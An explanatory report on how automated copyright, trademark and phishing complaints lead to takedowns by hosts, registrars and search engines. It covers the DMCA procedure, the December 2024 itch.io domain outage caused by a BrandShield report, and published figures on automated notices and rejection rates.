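# Disproportionate takedowns when automated complaints meet automated abuse handling

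## What happens between a complaint and a takedown?

Almost everything on the web reaches readers through companies that did not write it. A host stores the pages, a search engine links to them, and a registrar sells the domain name. Anyone who believes that a page breaks the law or endangers the public can complain to one of these companies, which can then cut off access without waiting for a court. In copyright, this practice is called notice and takedown, and a US statute has set out the steps since 1998. Trademark owners, banks and security firms send similar complaints about misuse of brands and about phishing, the use of fake pages to collect passwords or card numbers.

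Complaints go to intermediaries, the companies that connect publishers to readers and can cut that connection. For years, their staff read complaints that people had written by hand. *The Rise of the Robo Notice*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how that ended for the largest intermediaries. Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, because rights holders had begun to send them by software. Large services then built software to sort them. When software both sends and sorts complaints, someone can lose a whole website, an account or a portfolio of domains over a small or mistaken complaint before any person has looked at it.

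### From detection to appeal

Suppose a hobbyist runs a website with 300 reviews of coffee machines. One review shows a manufacturer's logo and two of its product photographs. The manufacturer pays a monitoring vendor, a company that searches the web for misuse of its clients' works and brands, then complains on their behalf.

The vendor's software finds the page. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), a dispute between record companies and an internet service provider, describes one such system. The vendor MarkMonitor ran software that detected people sharing copyrighted songs, traced the activity to an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), and worked out which provider served that address. MarkMonitor then sent the provider a notice. The provider, Cox, received 163,148 notices over about two years,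 more than 200 a day. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026), from the company that runs WordPress.com, describes vendors that now submit AI-generated notices in bulk, some of them about material that Automattic does not host.

*No Red Flags Here*, by Ball and Dumaine, recounts how, in *Athos v. YouTube*, a US appeals court distinguished finding a copy from finding an infringement. The court found that YouTube's matching tools can pick out copies of a film but cannot do the legal analysis that separates an infringing copy from a licensed one or from fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching. Two product photographs in a review might well qualify as fair use, but software that only matches images cannot determine whether they do.

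The next step is intake, when the complaint arrives by email, through a web form, or through an API, which lets one program submit requests directly to another. Cloudflare protects and speeds up millions of websites, and hosts content for some of them. *Cloudflare Reports Surge in Streaming Piracy Takedowns, Removes 20k+ Storage Accounts* (Van der Sar, 2025) links a 3,800% rise in the company's copyright takedown actions to more automated enforcement, including direct API access for rights holders.

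The company's staff or software must then decide whether the complaint is complete, whether it concerns material the company controls, and whether it is right. At Automattic, staff review each copyright notice and may refuse one that is formally complete but targets fair use. By contrast, Cloudflare's *Transparency Report H2 2025* shows that between July and December 2025 the company acted on 67,941 copyright reports about content it hosted and handled 64,161 of them (94%) by automated means. It resolved 89% of its phishing reports the same way, with a median time of under an hour. Some of those resolutions must have ended without a takedown, since Cloudflare resolved 229,797 phishing reports by software but acted on only 177,864 in all. Cloudflare does not specify whether "automated means" refers to fixed rules, machine-learning models or something else.

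Software can also escalate, meaning that it takes action that reaches further than the complaint. After copyright reports, Cloudflare looked for signs that linked the accounts involved to others, and automatically ended storage service for 59,843 related accounts. Nobody had complained about each of those accounts individually. The escalation need not be a mistake, since a pirate streaming operation may well open hundreds of accounts.

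The last step is the appeal. Every earlier step, from detection to removal, can run without anyone's involvement, so the first person to look closely at the coffee review could well be its author, after it has been removed. The hobbyist then has to notice the loss, find out who caused it, and write back. Cloudflare counted 840 appeals and counter-notices over phishing in that half-year, two over trademarks and none over copyright. The zero could mean that the copyright takedowns were accurate, or that their targets saw no point in replying.

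### What each intermediary can switch off

The vendor can often choose which of several intermediaries to complain to. Each intermediary has a smallest unit that it can remove or block, so this choice sets the minimum damage.

| Intermediary | What it does | Smallest thing it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Publishes users' posts, videos or listings | One post, video or listing |
| Host | Stores a website's files | One file or page, where it has access to the customer's storage |
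| Content delivery network | Passes on a site's traffic, keeps temporary copies and shields the site from attack | Its own service to a whole site; the original page stays with the host |
| Search engine | Links to pages | One search result |
| Registrar | Sells and manages domain names | One whole domain |
| Registry | Runs a whole domain ending, such as .online | One whole domain under that ending |
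| Browser blocklist | Lists addresses judged dangerous, which browsers check | One address or a whole domain, for people using those browsers |

Content delivery networks receive many complaints about pages they do not store, because their names often appear in a website's public records. Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* says the company passes such complaints on to the site's operator and host. Withdrawing its own service would be a poor substitute for removing a page, because Cloudflare cannot stop serving only a small part of a site, according to its *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds*. For phishing, it can take the milder step of showing visitors a warning page before the site. If a phishing domain is registered with Cloudflare, the company suspends it only when it cannot place such a warning.

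Registrars and registries cannot remove individual pieces of content from a website. Tucows, a registrar that puts its share at about a tenth of all domains, says it can only suspend a domain or force the owner to move it to a competitor, and that hosts can respond far more precisely. Registrars and registries can also lock a domain, which prevents transfer, deletion or changes to its details, but Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Effects of Actions* notes that a locked domain still leads visitors to the site. Suspension cuts off access to everything under the domain, which ARTICLE 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, compares to damming a river to catch a few fish. CircleID's *DNS Censorship Report Warns of Rising Domain Suspensions* adds that email under the domain stops working too. Registrars still cannot turn every complaint away, because their contracts with ICANN, which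 coordinates the domain name system, require them to act on phishing and certain other technical abuse.

A successful complaint to the hobbyist's host might take down one page out of 300, while the same complaint to the registrar could take down all 300 and disable the hobbyist's email address.

### The copyright procedure, step by step

US law sets out its most detailed takedown procedure for copyright. Section 512, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added to the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, offers intermediaries a safe harbour from paying damages for their users' infringement. It covers companies that transmit, cache, host or link to material, with different conditions for each. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that providers are never obligated to comply with a takedown notice, but those that do comply gain this protection.

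A valid notice must contain, in substance, six things:

1. the signature of someone authorised to act for the copyright owner;
2. the work that the sender believes someone has infringed;
3. the material to be removed, with enough information to locate it;
4. the sender's contact details;
5. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use;
6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner.

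The wording of the last item matters a great deal. A sender who lies about representing the manufacturer risks prosecution for perjury. The claim that the coffee review infringes carries no such risk, because the sender need only believe it in good faith. (A separate provision lets the victim sue over a knowing misrepresentation.)

A host that receives a valid notice must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. The statute gives no number of hours, and the Copyright Office says only that larger companies will generally have to move faster than small ones. The statute does not require the host to investigate first, or to remove anything beyond the material that the notice identifies. Ball and Dumaine report that in *Athos* the film owner wanted YouTube to search for other copies after each notice, and the court refused to require this because the DMCA does not make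 safe harbour depend on monitoring.

The host must then promptly tell the user about the removal. A user who thinks it was a mistake can send a counter-notice that identifies the removed material and gives the user's name, address and telephone number. The user must also consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court and swear, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith that the material was removed because of mistake or misidentification. The complainant's oath is lighter because it does not cover their stated belief that the complaint is right.

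The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant. It must restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant first reports having filed a lawsuit to stop the user. A mistaken notice therefore keeps a page offline for at least two weeks, even if the hobbyist replies within the hour.

This protection has gaps. A host has to restore material only to stay immune from its customer's claims over the removal, so the requirement matters only where the customer would otherwise have a claim. It covers hosted material but not search results, so a search engine that drops a link after a notice has no statutory duty to tell the site's owner or restore the link. A host that removes material on its own suspicion, without a notice, also doesn't have to tell the user to keep its safe harbour.

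Section 512 also extends enforcement from single items to whole accounts. To qualify for any safe harbour, a provider must adopt, announce and reasonably implement a policy of terminating "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances". The statute defines neither phrase, and companies have responded by counting notices. Cox told the U.S. Supreme Court that it sent a warning after the second notice about a subscriber, then cut access until the subscriber responded, then suspended service until the subscriber telephoned. After 13 notices, the subscriber faced termination. An internet provider can act only on a whole connection, and one IP address may serve a household, a coffee shop or a college dormitory.

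In March 2026 the Supreme Court reduced the threat of liability behind this process. Lower courts had upheld a finding that Cox was liable for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing, and a jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowledge alone is not enough. He added that the safe harbour is only a defence and creates no liability of its own. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence".

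Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling will change. A provider that drops the procedure still gives up a defence, though it is now less likely to need it. An article in the National Law Review argues that the ruling's logic extends to web hosts and content delivery networks and weakens the incentive to enforce repeat-infringer policies. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most providers will keep following the procedure anyway, for the extra protection. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) raises the option of Congress making some of the DMCA's requirements mandatory. The head of the Copyright Office has told senators that they may need to overturn the decision or create a system for blocking sites. IPWatchdog's *The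 Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) rejects that view.

### The same page under another label

The vendor could have complained about the coffee review on different grounds. The photographs support a copyright notice, the logo supports a trademark claim, and a logo beside a "buy now" button might be enough for detection software to flag phishing. The hobbyist's protections depend on which grounds the vendor uses, even though the page is the same.

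US law sets no form for trademark complaints, requires no oath and provides no counter-notice. Automattic points out that hosts also have no statutory safe harbour for these complaints, and Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* says trademark law keeps an older and potentially broader rule on when intermediaries are liable for other people's infringement. A cautious host therefore has a reason to remove content and no set procedure for restoring it. Companies handle these complaints differently. Automattic assesses whether each use of a mark infringes, and in the second half of 2024 it removed content in response to only 57 of 1,044 trademark notices. It says that most of these allegations come from owners trying to suppress criticism of their brands. Cloudflare voluntarily applies the DMCA's procedure, including counter-notice, to trademark complaints about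 content it hosts.

Disputes over a domain name itself follow a different process. Under ICANN's Uniform Domain-Name Dispute Resolution Policy, the registrar locks the name, and a panel decides the case before anyone transfers or deletes it. The policy covers names that resemble someone else's trademark, so it doesn't help a hobbyist whose domain name is unobjectionable but who faces a complaint about a logo on one page.

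Phishing reports have no statutory counter-notice either. Companies have good reason to handle them quickly, because a fake bank page can do its damage in an afternoon, and a two-week exchange of letters would protect only the thief. But a report against an innocent page is handled just as quickly, and the page's owner depends on whatever review the company chooses to offer. Cloudflare, for example, says it will restore access to hosted content removed after a copyright or trademark complaint if the user sends a valid counter-notice and the complainant does not sue. For other kinds of abuse, it says only that it *may* restore access if the operator's response makes that appropriate.

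A complaint's label can also change after the provider receives it. Cloudflare received 23,280 trademark reports in the second half of 2025, up from 4,861 in the previous six months, and treated a significant portion of them as phishing. Many of those decisions were probably right, since a fake bank page nearly always carries the bank's logo. But website owners can lose the promised chance to file a counter-notice because of a reclassification they never see.

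### False positives and proportionality

A takedown can go wrong in two ways. One is the false positive, a finding of a violation where there is none. Detection software can produce one by matching the wrong file, a vendor can pass it on unchecked, and an intermediary can act on it. Where the law leaves room for argument, it may be hard to say whether a complaint is a false positive. *The Rise of the Robo Notice* reports on a sample of 1,800 requests sent to Google Search in 2013, nearly all aimed at file-sharing sites. About 4.2% were clear errors that targeted the wrong content, and 28.9% had features that cast doubt on the claim, such as a plausible argument for fair use. The sample represented 108 million requests, so 4.2% corresponds to about 4.5 million clear errors.

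The other failure is a lack of proportionality, which can occur even when the complaint is correct. A proportionate measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps stop the harm. It must also be no wider than needed, so that no milder step would work about as well, and the harm it causes must not outweigh the benefit. Suppose the coffee photographs do infringe, and the registrar suspends the whole domain. The suspension is only partly suitable because, as Tucows observes, the owner can point a new domain at the same content within minutes. It is far wider than needed if the host could have deleted two images. Its harm also outweighs its benefit, because it takes down 299 lawful reviews to protect two photographs.

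US copyright law contains a test very similar to this one, though not under that name. Before ordering a provider to block material under section 512, a court must consider the burden on the provider, the harm to the copyright owner, whether the order would be effective without interfering with lawful material elsewhere, and whether a less burdensome and comparably effective means exists. This requirement applies only to courts, so a company that acts on a complaint without a court order does not have to consider any of these factors.

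## How did a complaint about one page take all of itch.io offline?

Itch.io is an online marketplace where independent developers sell or give away video games, along with comics and music. In December 2024 the whole site went offline for about five hours because of a complaint about one fan page, which itch.io had deleted days before the outage.

Most of the detail comes from Leaf Corcoran, who founded itch.io and wrote about the outage while it was happening. Three other companies gave short statements: Funko, which makes collectible figurines; BrandShield, a monitoring vendor that works for Funko; and iwantmyname, the registrar that managed the itch.io domain.

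### A deleted page and an open ticket

*Funko Fusion*, a video game with characters in the style of Funko's figurines, came out in September 2024, and an itch.io user made a page about it. The page had some screenshots and links to the game's official site, according to a Hacker News post by Corcoran that Aftermath's *Itch Goes Down, Blames...The Company That Makes Funko Pops* reproduces in full. BrandShield's software found the page, and BrandShield sent separate reports to Linode, which hosts itch.io, and to iwantmyname. According to Corcoran, both reports alleged "fraud and phishing".

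The reports reached Corcoran on about 2 or 3 December, five or six days before the outage. He says he removed the page, disabled the account of the user who had made it, and told both companies. Linode confirmed this and closed its case. Iwantmyname did not answer, and Corcoran told the gaming site Polygon that it sent no warning over the following days, in an interview relayed by Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Itch.io Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications*.

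The site went down at around 2 am US Eastern time on Monday 9 December, according to *Itch.io went offline due to a ‘trash AI-powered’ phishing report* (Warren, 2024). Corcoran got an alert and looked at the registrar's control panel, which showed the domain's status as "serverHold". A domain on hold drops out of the system that turns names into IP addresses, so browsers can't find the site. He emailed iwantmyname's abuse and support addresses, heard nothing, and then posted on social media. A screenshot in Know Your Meme's *2024 itch.io Takedown* (2024) shows itch.io's first post timestamped 2:11 am, with no time zone. If that is Eastern time, he posted within minutes of the site going down. The post drew more than six million views in a day.

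Itch.io's servers were running the whole time, and anyone who typed in the site's IP address could still reach it, though few visitors would know to try. About two hours after the first posts, itch.io said it would probably wait rather than move to a new domain. It had considered moving, but outside services depended on the old domain, according to Popverse's *itch.io claims that Funko Pop's "AI Powered" brand protection software BrandShield got*. It would reconsider if the outage passed eight hours.

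According to Warren, the domain came back at around 7 am Eastern. The times in Stevivor's Australian report, *itch.io says Funko used “trash AI powered” report to take it offline*, imply that it was offline for six hours instead of five. Some users in other countries had trouble reaching the site for a while longer.

### What the companies said

BrandShield said it had reported an infringement and asked for the removal of one URL, "not of the entire itch.io domain". It said the service providers had decided on the wider takedown. Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) reports this alongside Funko's statement that a brand protection partner had found a page "imitating the Funko Fusion development website", that the resulting request concerned only that page, and that Funko had not asked for the removal of itch.io. Funko sent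 the same statement when Rascal asked for comment for *Funko inadvertently disables itch.io’s whole website, blames third-party brand protection*.

Corcoran called BrandShield "the malicious actor in all of this" and posted that Funko had phoned his mother. The message he showed mentions a call from an unnamed company about "accusatory statements" on social media. Funko's statement, which came about an hour later, according to GamingOnLinux (2024), does not mention a call.

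In a one-sentence statement to Polygon, quoted by Game World Observer (2024), Iwantmyname said it had reinstated the domain after the registrant "finally responded to our notice" and took appropriate action. Corcoran says he had responded days before, but Slashdot reports that the registrar's owner later told him the reply had never arrived. Both sides could be right if the email went astray or a spam filter caught it. Itch.io posted that night that the registrar had ignored the reply, and later that nobody had read it, but these were guesses from outside the company.

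### What is documented and what is inferred

Nobody disputes that BrandShield reported the page, that iwantmyname contacted itch.io about it, or that the domain went down and came back. The claim that BrandShield reported the page as phishing is less certain than the coverage suggests. Many articles state it as fact, as does a readers' note that X attached to Funko's statement, but the note's source is "the person who runs itch", and the articles rely on him too. He is probably right, since he had seen both reports and BrandShield did not deny the claim in its statements, which refer to an "infringement" and an "abuse".

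Corcoran's explanation for the label is weaker. He thinks BrandShield alleged fraud because that was "likely to cause escalation". But Funko says the page imitated an official website, and impersonation is close enough to phishing that an analyst, or a program with a short list of categories, could have chosen the label even if nobody meant to bring down the site.

It's also unclear how much of the report a person wrote or read. BrandShield's chief executive, Yoav Keren, told Warren that the company's AI-driven platform detects and analyses threats, and that its security staff and lawyers then "decide on what actions should be taken". Keren was describing a general procedure, and did not say that anyone had opened this page or who had written the report. Video Games Chronicle quotes a version of the statement that doesn't mention the staff. In *Indie games site Itch.io temporarily taken down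 by Funko*, PC Gamer reported struggling to find a promise on BrandShield's website that competent people vet the requests. Six months later, a post on BrandShield's own site, *How Digital Risk Protection is Redefining Cybersecurity in the AI Era* (Todoros, 2025), described a platform "backed by human expertise" that also enables "automated takedowns".

If a trained BrandShield reviewer did approve the report, they either mistook a fan page for fraud or didn't look closely. If nobody approved it, Keren's description does not fit the case he was asked about.

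Corcoran was guessing about the registrar's part. "I'm assuming no one on their end 'closed' the ticket", he wrote, so that an automatic system disabled the domain after a set number of days. Game World Observer repeats the sentence without "I'm assuming", which presents his guess as fact. If the registrar restored the domain because the customer had "finally responded", as Iwantmyname's statement says, it presumably disabled the domain because the customer had not, which suggests a deadline. But an employee working through old tickets could have enforced that deadline as well as software could. The outage happened at an hour when nobody was answering email, which points slightly towards software.

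Most of the coverage missed a distinction that matters for the "serverHold" status. ICANN (2011) explains in a guide that registries set the status codes beginning with "server", while registrars have codes of their own. So iwantmyname may have asked the .io registry to impose the hold, or its control panel may have used the term loosely. The registry could have acted alone, but iwantmyname's statement makes that unlikely. Nominet's *Locks*, from the registry for .uk, also says that under this status the registry must not publish the records that direct visitors to a site, yet Warren reported that the domain was pointing to IP addresses that itch.io did not own. A log of changes to the domain would clear this up, but none of the companies' statements includes one.

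### Where someone could have stopped it

At least six different actions could have kept the site online.

| Link in the chain | What happened | What would have prevented the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | BrandShield's software flagged a fan page | Looking for signs of actual phishing, such as a form that collects passwords |
| Label | BrandShield alleged fraud and phishing, according to Corcoran | Filing a copyright or trademark complaint |
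| Recipient | BrandShield wrote to both the host and the registrar | Writing to itch.io or Linode first, and to the registrar only if they failed to act |
| Registrar's first look | Iwantmyname contacted itch.io and kept the case open | Opening the page, then leaving the matter to the host |
| Reply | Corcoran says he answered; the registrar's owner says nothing arrived | A receipt for each reply, so that a missing receipt shows a lost email; a second message from Corcoran |
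| Deadline | Iwantmyname or its software had the domain disabled | Checking whether the page was still there, or sending a final warning |

The check at the deadline is the most convincing of these, because it would have worked whichever version of the disputed facts is true, whether Corcoran's email was lost, ignored or never opened, and whether a person or a program acted on the ticket. Anyone who clicked on the reported link would have seen that the page was gone, and a program could have checked in a second. Another registrar, 123 Reg, tells people who report phishing that the website "must be live and contain a login area" (*Reporting abuse*). The itch.io page failed the first condition from the day Corcoran deleted it and, from his description, probably never met the second.

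The *Guide to Registrar Abuse Reporting Practices*, from the registrars' trade group RrSG, says a registrar that cannot confirm the abuse is unlikely to act. ICANN's *Registrar Abuse Reports* says registrars must take "reasonable and prompt steps to investigate" the abuse reports they receive. ICANN's contract covers generic endings such as .com, not country-code endings such as .io, so its rules serve only as a comparison here. Even so, it's hard to see how an investigation on 9 December could have missed that the page no longer existed.

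A single change by BrandShield would also have prevented the outage. BrandShield says it asked for the removal of only one URL, and that may well be true. But a registrar can only switch off a whole domain, so when asked to remove one page, it must either do nothing or take the whole site offline. ICANN's *Advisory* on registrars' duties acknowledges that someone other than the registrar may be best placed to stop an abuse. Itch.io could delete the page itself, and did. In *Indie Game Marketplace Itch.io Gets Taken Down in Unlikely IP Crossfire*, an article on the hardware site TechPowerUp, Cpt.Jank says BrandShield notified itch.io as well as the registrar, but Corcoran mentions only the reports that came through Linode and iwantmyname. Cpt.Jank also argues that a quick human review at either BrandShield or the registrar would probably have caught the mistake.

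If Corcoran's account is right, itch.io's host, Linode, received much the same allegation as the registrar in the same week, and closed the case without further action after he sent it much the same answer. The bad report was therefore not enough to cause the outage by itself. The registrar also treated silence as grounds for disabling the domain, and either lost or overlooked Corcoran's reply. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* spreads the blame in a similar way, but also doubts that the page deserved any complaint. That is arguable, since screenshots of a commercial game can raise a real copyright question, though such a question would not justify a fraud report.

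Corcoran could perhaps have followed up when the registrar failed to confirm, but that is a lot to expect of someone who had already done what the complaint asked and whose host had told him the matter was closed. Once the domain was down, he had no quick way to reach anybody. ICANN's rules require registrars to staff an abuse line around the clock for police and similar authorities, but the passage includes no such requirement for customers whose domain has just stopped working. A customer line would not have prevented the outage, but it might have shortened it from five hours to one.

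Slashdot quotes BrandShield's advertising claim that it can "detect and remove" impersonations "with over 98% success". If success means that the reported page comes down, this case counts as a success even though all of itch.io went offline.

### One page against a million

Itch.io lists over one million products, according to The Daily Dot's *Indie gaming site owner says Funko Pops escalated takedown request* (2024). Popverse gives a similar figure for games alone, while Slashdot reports more than 200,000 games. The disputed page was therefore somewhere between one in 200,000 and one in a million of the listings the registrar took offline.

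The estimate can also include time. A million listings offline for five hours is five million listing-hours, equivalent to one page being offline for about 570 years, or about 114 years using the lower count. These numbers are crude. Most listings on a site like this probably get few visitors in any given hour, and the files were safe on the servers.

They also leave out some of the harm. Customers could not download games they had paid for, and the site's charity bundles and game jams (events where people build games to a deadline) stopped. Some users had used their itch.io address as their username on the social network Bluesky, and Warren reports that those usernames showed as invalid until the domain returned. PC Gamer points to hours of lost sales for itch.io and the developers who depend on it, but gives no figure. Stevivor notes that it could have been worse, since the outage missed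 the site's big autumn sale.

Disabling the domain had no benefit, because the page had already been gone for days. If the page had been a real phishing page and still online, disabling the domain would have protected some people, but itch.io could have protected them just as well by deleting that one page.

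## How much of the chain is automated, and how often is it wrong?

It's hard to tell from public figures how many outages like itch.io's there have been. The largest sets of figures cover copyright complaints to search engines and platforms, whereas itch.io went down over a report to a registrar. Those figures still show how much of the work software does and roughly how often it goes wrong.

Software sends nearly all takedown requests. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, rights holders asked Google to remove more than five billion URLs (web addresses) from its search results in 2025, which is over 14 million a day, or close to 10,000 a minute. Link-Busters, a monitoring vendor that works for major book publishers, sent 3.2 billion of them. The next two senders, Rivendell and MG Premium, sent about 420 million and 390 million, so these three companies account for roughly four-fifths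 of the total.

Bulk senders dominated the system well before that. For *Who Watches the Watchmen*, Ibosiola, Castro and colleagues (2019) collected a year of complaints from Lumen, a public database of takedown notices. They found that 38,523 senders reported 1.05 billion URLs in 2017. The busiest tenth of senders reported all but about 550,000 of these. About 9% of the senders were enforcing their own copyrights, and most of the rest worked for someone else.

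It is harder to tell how much of the receiving end is automated. Google explains little about how it handles requests, but TorrentFreak infers from the volume that an algorithm approves removals unless something looks clearly wrong. *The Rise of the Robo Notice*, an older paper, similarly concludes that almost none of the notices received a substantive examination, even though it describes Google as a pioneer of automated sorting that also invested heavily in human review.

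Other companies differ widely in how much they automate. YouTube's Content ID system compares new videos with files that rights holders have supplied, and handles most claims without a person sending or reviewing them. Cloudflare, as the first section showed, automatically handles 94% of copyright reports about content it hosts. At Automattic, staff read every copyright notice, so only the sender's half of the chain is automated.

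### What Google did with five billion links

Google sorts reported URLs into four outcomes. None of them is an error rate, though the last one can look like it.

| Outcome | Share in 2025 | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | About 54% | Google dropped the link from its results | Whether the page infringed anything |
| Not in index | About 35% | Google had no such link to remove, so it blocked the URL in advance | Whether the page was pirated, innocent or nonexistent |
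| Duplicate | About 8% | Someone had already reported the URL | Whether the first report was right |
| No action | About 3% | Google saw a problem with the report | How many bad reports Google failed to spot |

The 3% counts only reports that Google rejected, so it excludes every mistake that led to a removal. Each year rights holders report pages on IMDb, Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, dictionaries and official government websites. TorrentFreak says Google is typically good at spotting these errors, as long as the site has a certain audience and reputation. If so, the mistakes that get through will mostly affect pages on little-known sites, such as the 300 coffee machine reviews in the first section.

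A "not in index" report can be accurate, because pirate sites often move to new addresses and vendors' software finds or predicts those addresses before Google does. Some of these reports are probably the sender's mistakes, but nobody will notice a bad guess, since the owner of a page that has never appeared in search results has no lost traffic to investigate.

Google's public dashboard stopped updating in May 2026, but the company kept adding data to a file that anyone can download. Van der Sar used that file in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* to bring the figures up to 28 November. The number of URLs reported each month rose from 397 million in January to 478 million in April, then stayed between 525 million and 560 million from May to September. It fell to 394 million in October and was 343 million for the first 28 days of November. Senders had reported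 5.25 billion URLs by then, or nearly 16 million a day.

The autumn drop came from one vendor, Link-Busters. In late September it was sending close to 10 million URLs on a typical day, which looks like a cap. On 4 October it reported 481. Its monthly output fell from roughly 280 million URLs in September to 94 million in October and 42 million in November, and the cause is unknown. The total for all senders fell by 157 million, or more than a quarter, between September and October. Link-Busters' own output fell by more than that, about 186 million, so all the other senders combined must have sent slightly more than before. The drop in the total is therefore not good evidence of a similar drop in piracy.

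The share of reported URLs that were not in Google's index rose from about a quarter in May to 54% in November. Van der Sar attributes this largely to Aylo, which owns Pornhub and MG Premium. Aylo reported 125 million URLs in October and 130 million in November. In every month since May, between 80% and 94% of the URLs it reported were not in the index. The most reported site of the year was an adult site with 194 million reported URLs, of which 98% were not indexed. By contrast, Google removed at least 90% of the URLs reported for the main addresses of Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books.

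Part of that rise is due to a smaller total. The number of unindexed URLs grew by roughly a third, from about 136 million in May (a quarter of the total) to about 185 million in November (54%). Their share more than doubled because Link-Busters was sending far fewer of the book links that Google nearly always removes. The mix of outcomes can therefore change sharply without any sender becoming more or less careful.

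### Notices about pages with nothing on them

Automattic handles far fewer notices than Google, but its staff look at the pages. WordPress.com processed 2,431 copyright notices in the second half of 2025, 20% more than a year earlier. One vendor, Enforcity, sent 838 of them, or 34%. Enforcity sells takedown services to people who make a living on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for adult content. Automattic says that Enforcity's notices were AI-generated and that it could not act on any of them because the content they complained about did not exist.

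Steve Blythe, Automattic's head of policy and process, told TorrentFreak that some of the links went to static pages with no content. Others were WordPress.com search addresses in which the complainant had already filled in the keywords, and the searches returned no results.

The notices began around August 2025. Automattic contacted Enforcity several times from September and received assurances, but was still getting hundreds of notices in January 2026. The notices stopped some weeks later. Automattic suspects that vendors are paid by volume.

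In a reply to TorrentFreak, Enforcity called itself an AI-powered service and said it was refining its "AI validation safeguards" in case "technical or URL-structure factors" had made some notices unusable. It said it was also checking whether someone had submitted notices in its name without permission. It did not directly address the claim that the content didn't exist, but cited a 95.6% removal rate for the URLs it reports to Google.

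That figure is a weak defence because Google removes most of the links it receives, apparently without human review. In fairness to Enforcity, Google and WordPress.com also receive different links. A vendor might be right nearly every time when it reports known pirate sites to Google, yet be very bad at finding infringing material on WordPress.com.

Enforcity gave Automattic's staff a lot of extra work, but the company's rejection rate was high long before Enforcity arrived. Automattic rejected 86% of all the notices it received in that half-year, and if all 838 Enforcity notices were among the rejections, the rate for everyone else was still about 79%. TorrentFreak's *WordPress Rejected 83% of all DMCA Takedown Notices Last Year* reported almost the same rate for 2020, before today's generative AI tools were in wide use, and said the rejections were often due to inaccurate automated processes.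 Since 2014, only 27% of the 123,211 notices that WordPress.com has processed have led to any removal.

At Google, vendors with similar clients have done more visible damage. 404 Media's *How OnlyFans Piracy Is Ruining the Internet for Everyone*, published in 2025, reports that some companies working for adult creators turned to automation to cope with the workload, and that Google then dropped completely unrelated pages from its search results. Red Hot Cyber's *The Battle Between OnlyFans and Google* gives the example of an article about Instagram's virtual therapists that disappeared after a complaint from the company Takedowns AI. As 404 Media also stresses, people copy the creators' paid content all over the internet, and the creators have few ways to stop it. These reports establish that innocent pages get removed, but they can't show how often.

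### Refusals, disputes and reversals

Companies publish very different rates, and someone in a hurry could use them to argue that automated complaints are nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

| Service and period | What it counts | Number | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search, 2025 | URLs | Over 5 billion | 3% no action |
| Bing, January to June 2026 | URLs | 254.7 million | 0.29% rejected |
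| WordPress.com, July to December 2025 | Notices | 2,431 | 86% rejected |
| Reddit, January to June 2026 | Notices | 66,221 | 30% rejected |
| YouTube Content ID, 2025 | Claims | 2.5 billion | 0.51% disputed |
| YouTube web form, 2025 | Removals | About 2.7 million | 9.9% appealed |

A rejection rate depends on the recipient as well as the sender. Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* puts Bing's acceptance rate at 99.71%, but that figure leaves out requests that failed a preliminary review, including some of the worst. Automattic counts careless and incomplete notices as rejections and has attributed most of its high rejection rate to them. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but the two percentages measure different things. Whether a notice is complete also doesn't show whether its infringement claim is valid.

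The results also depend on whether one counts notices or the items they list. One notice can list a single photograph or thousands of links, and the requests that Google received between May and November 2026 listed about 286 URLs each on average. Van der Sar found in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit rejected 30% of notices but removed only 55% of the 465,803 posts, comments and other items reported. The rejected notices covered 109,706 items, so there were about 97,000 more that Reddit did not remove even though it hadn't rejected the notice outright. Users may have deleted some of these already, and senders may have reported others twice.

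Some of Reddit's refusals required judgement, including two cases where a matching program would have found a genuine copy. A religious organisation wanted to remove two posts that reproduced an internal announcement with a lot of commentary and criticism, and Reddit kept them up as fair use. An Australian complained about a photograph of their business card, which read "Gentleman of Leisure", and Reddit left the photograph up because it found no creative elements on the card.

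A dispute rate mostly measures whether users think objecting is worth the effort. Content ID lets a rights holder block a video, track it or take its advertising money, and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that claimants took the money in over 90% of cases. Someone whose holiday video earns nothing has little reason to dispute a claim over background music, even if the claim is wrong. A successful request through YouTube's web form takes the video down, and uploaders appealed 9.9% of these removals, about 19 times the rate for Content ID. The web form may well attract worse complaints, but uploaders also have more to lose when their video is removed.

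YouTube has found these numbers reassuring. Its first report on the subject, which YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* introduced in 2021, pointed to few disputes relative to total claims, particularly for its automatic tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the figures at the time but objected to what it called the "spin". EFF's objection is reasonable, because the lack of a dispute is weak evidence that a claim was correct.

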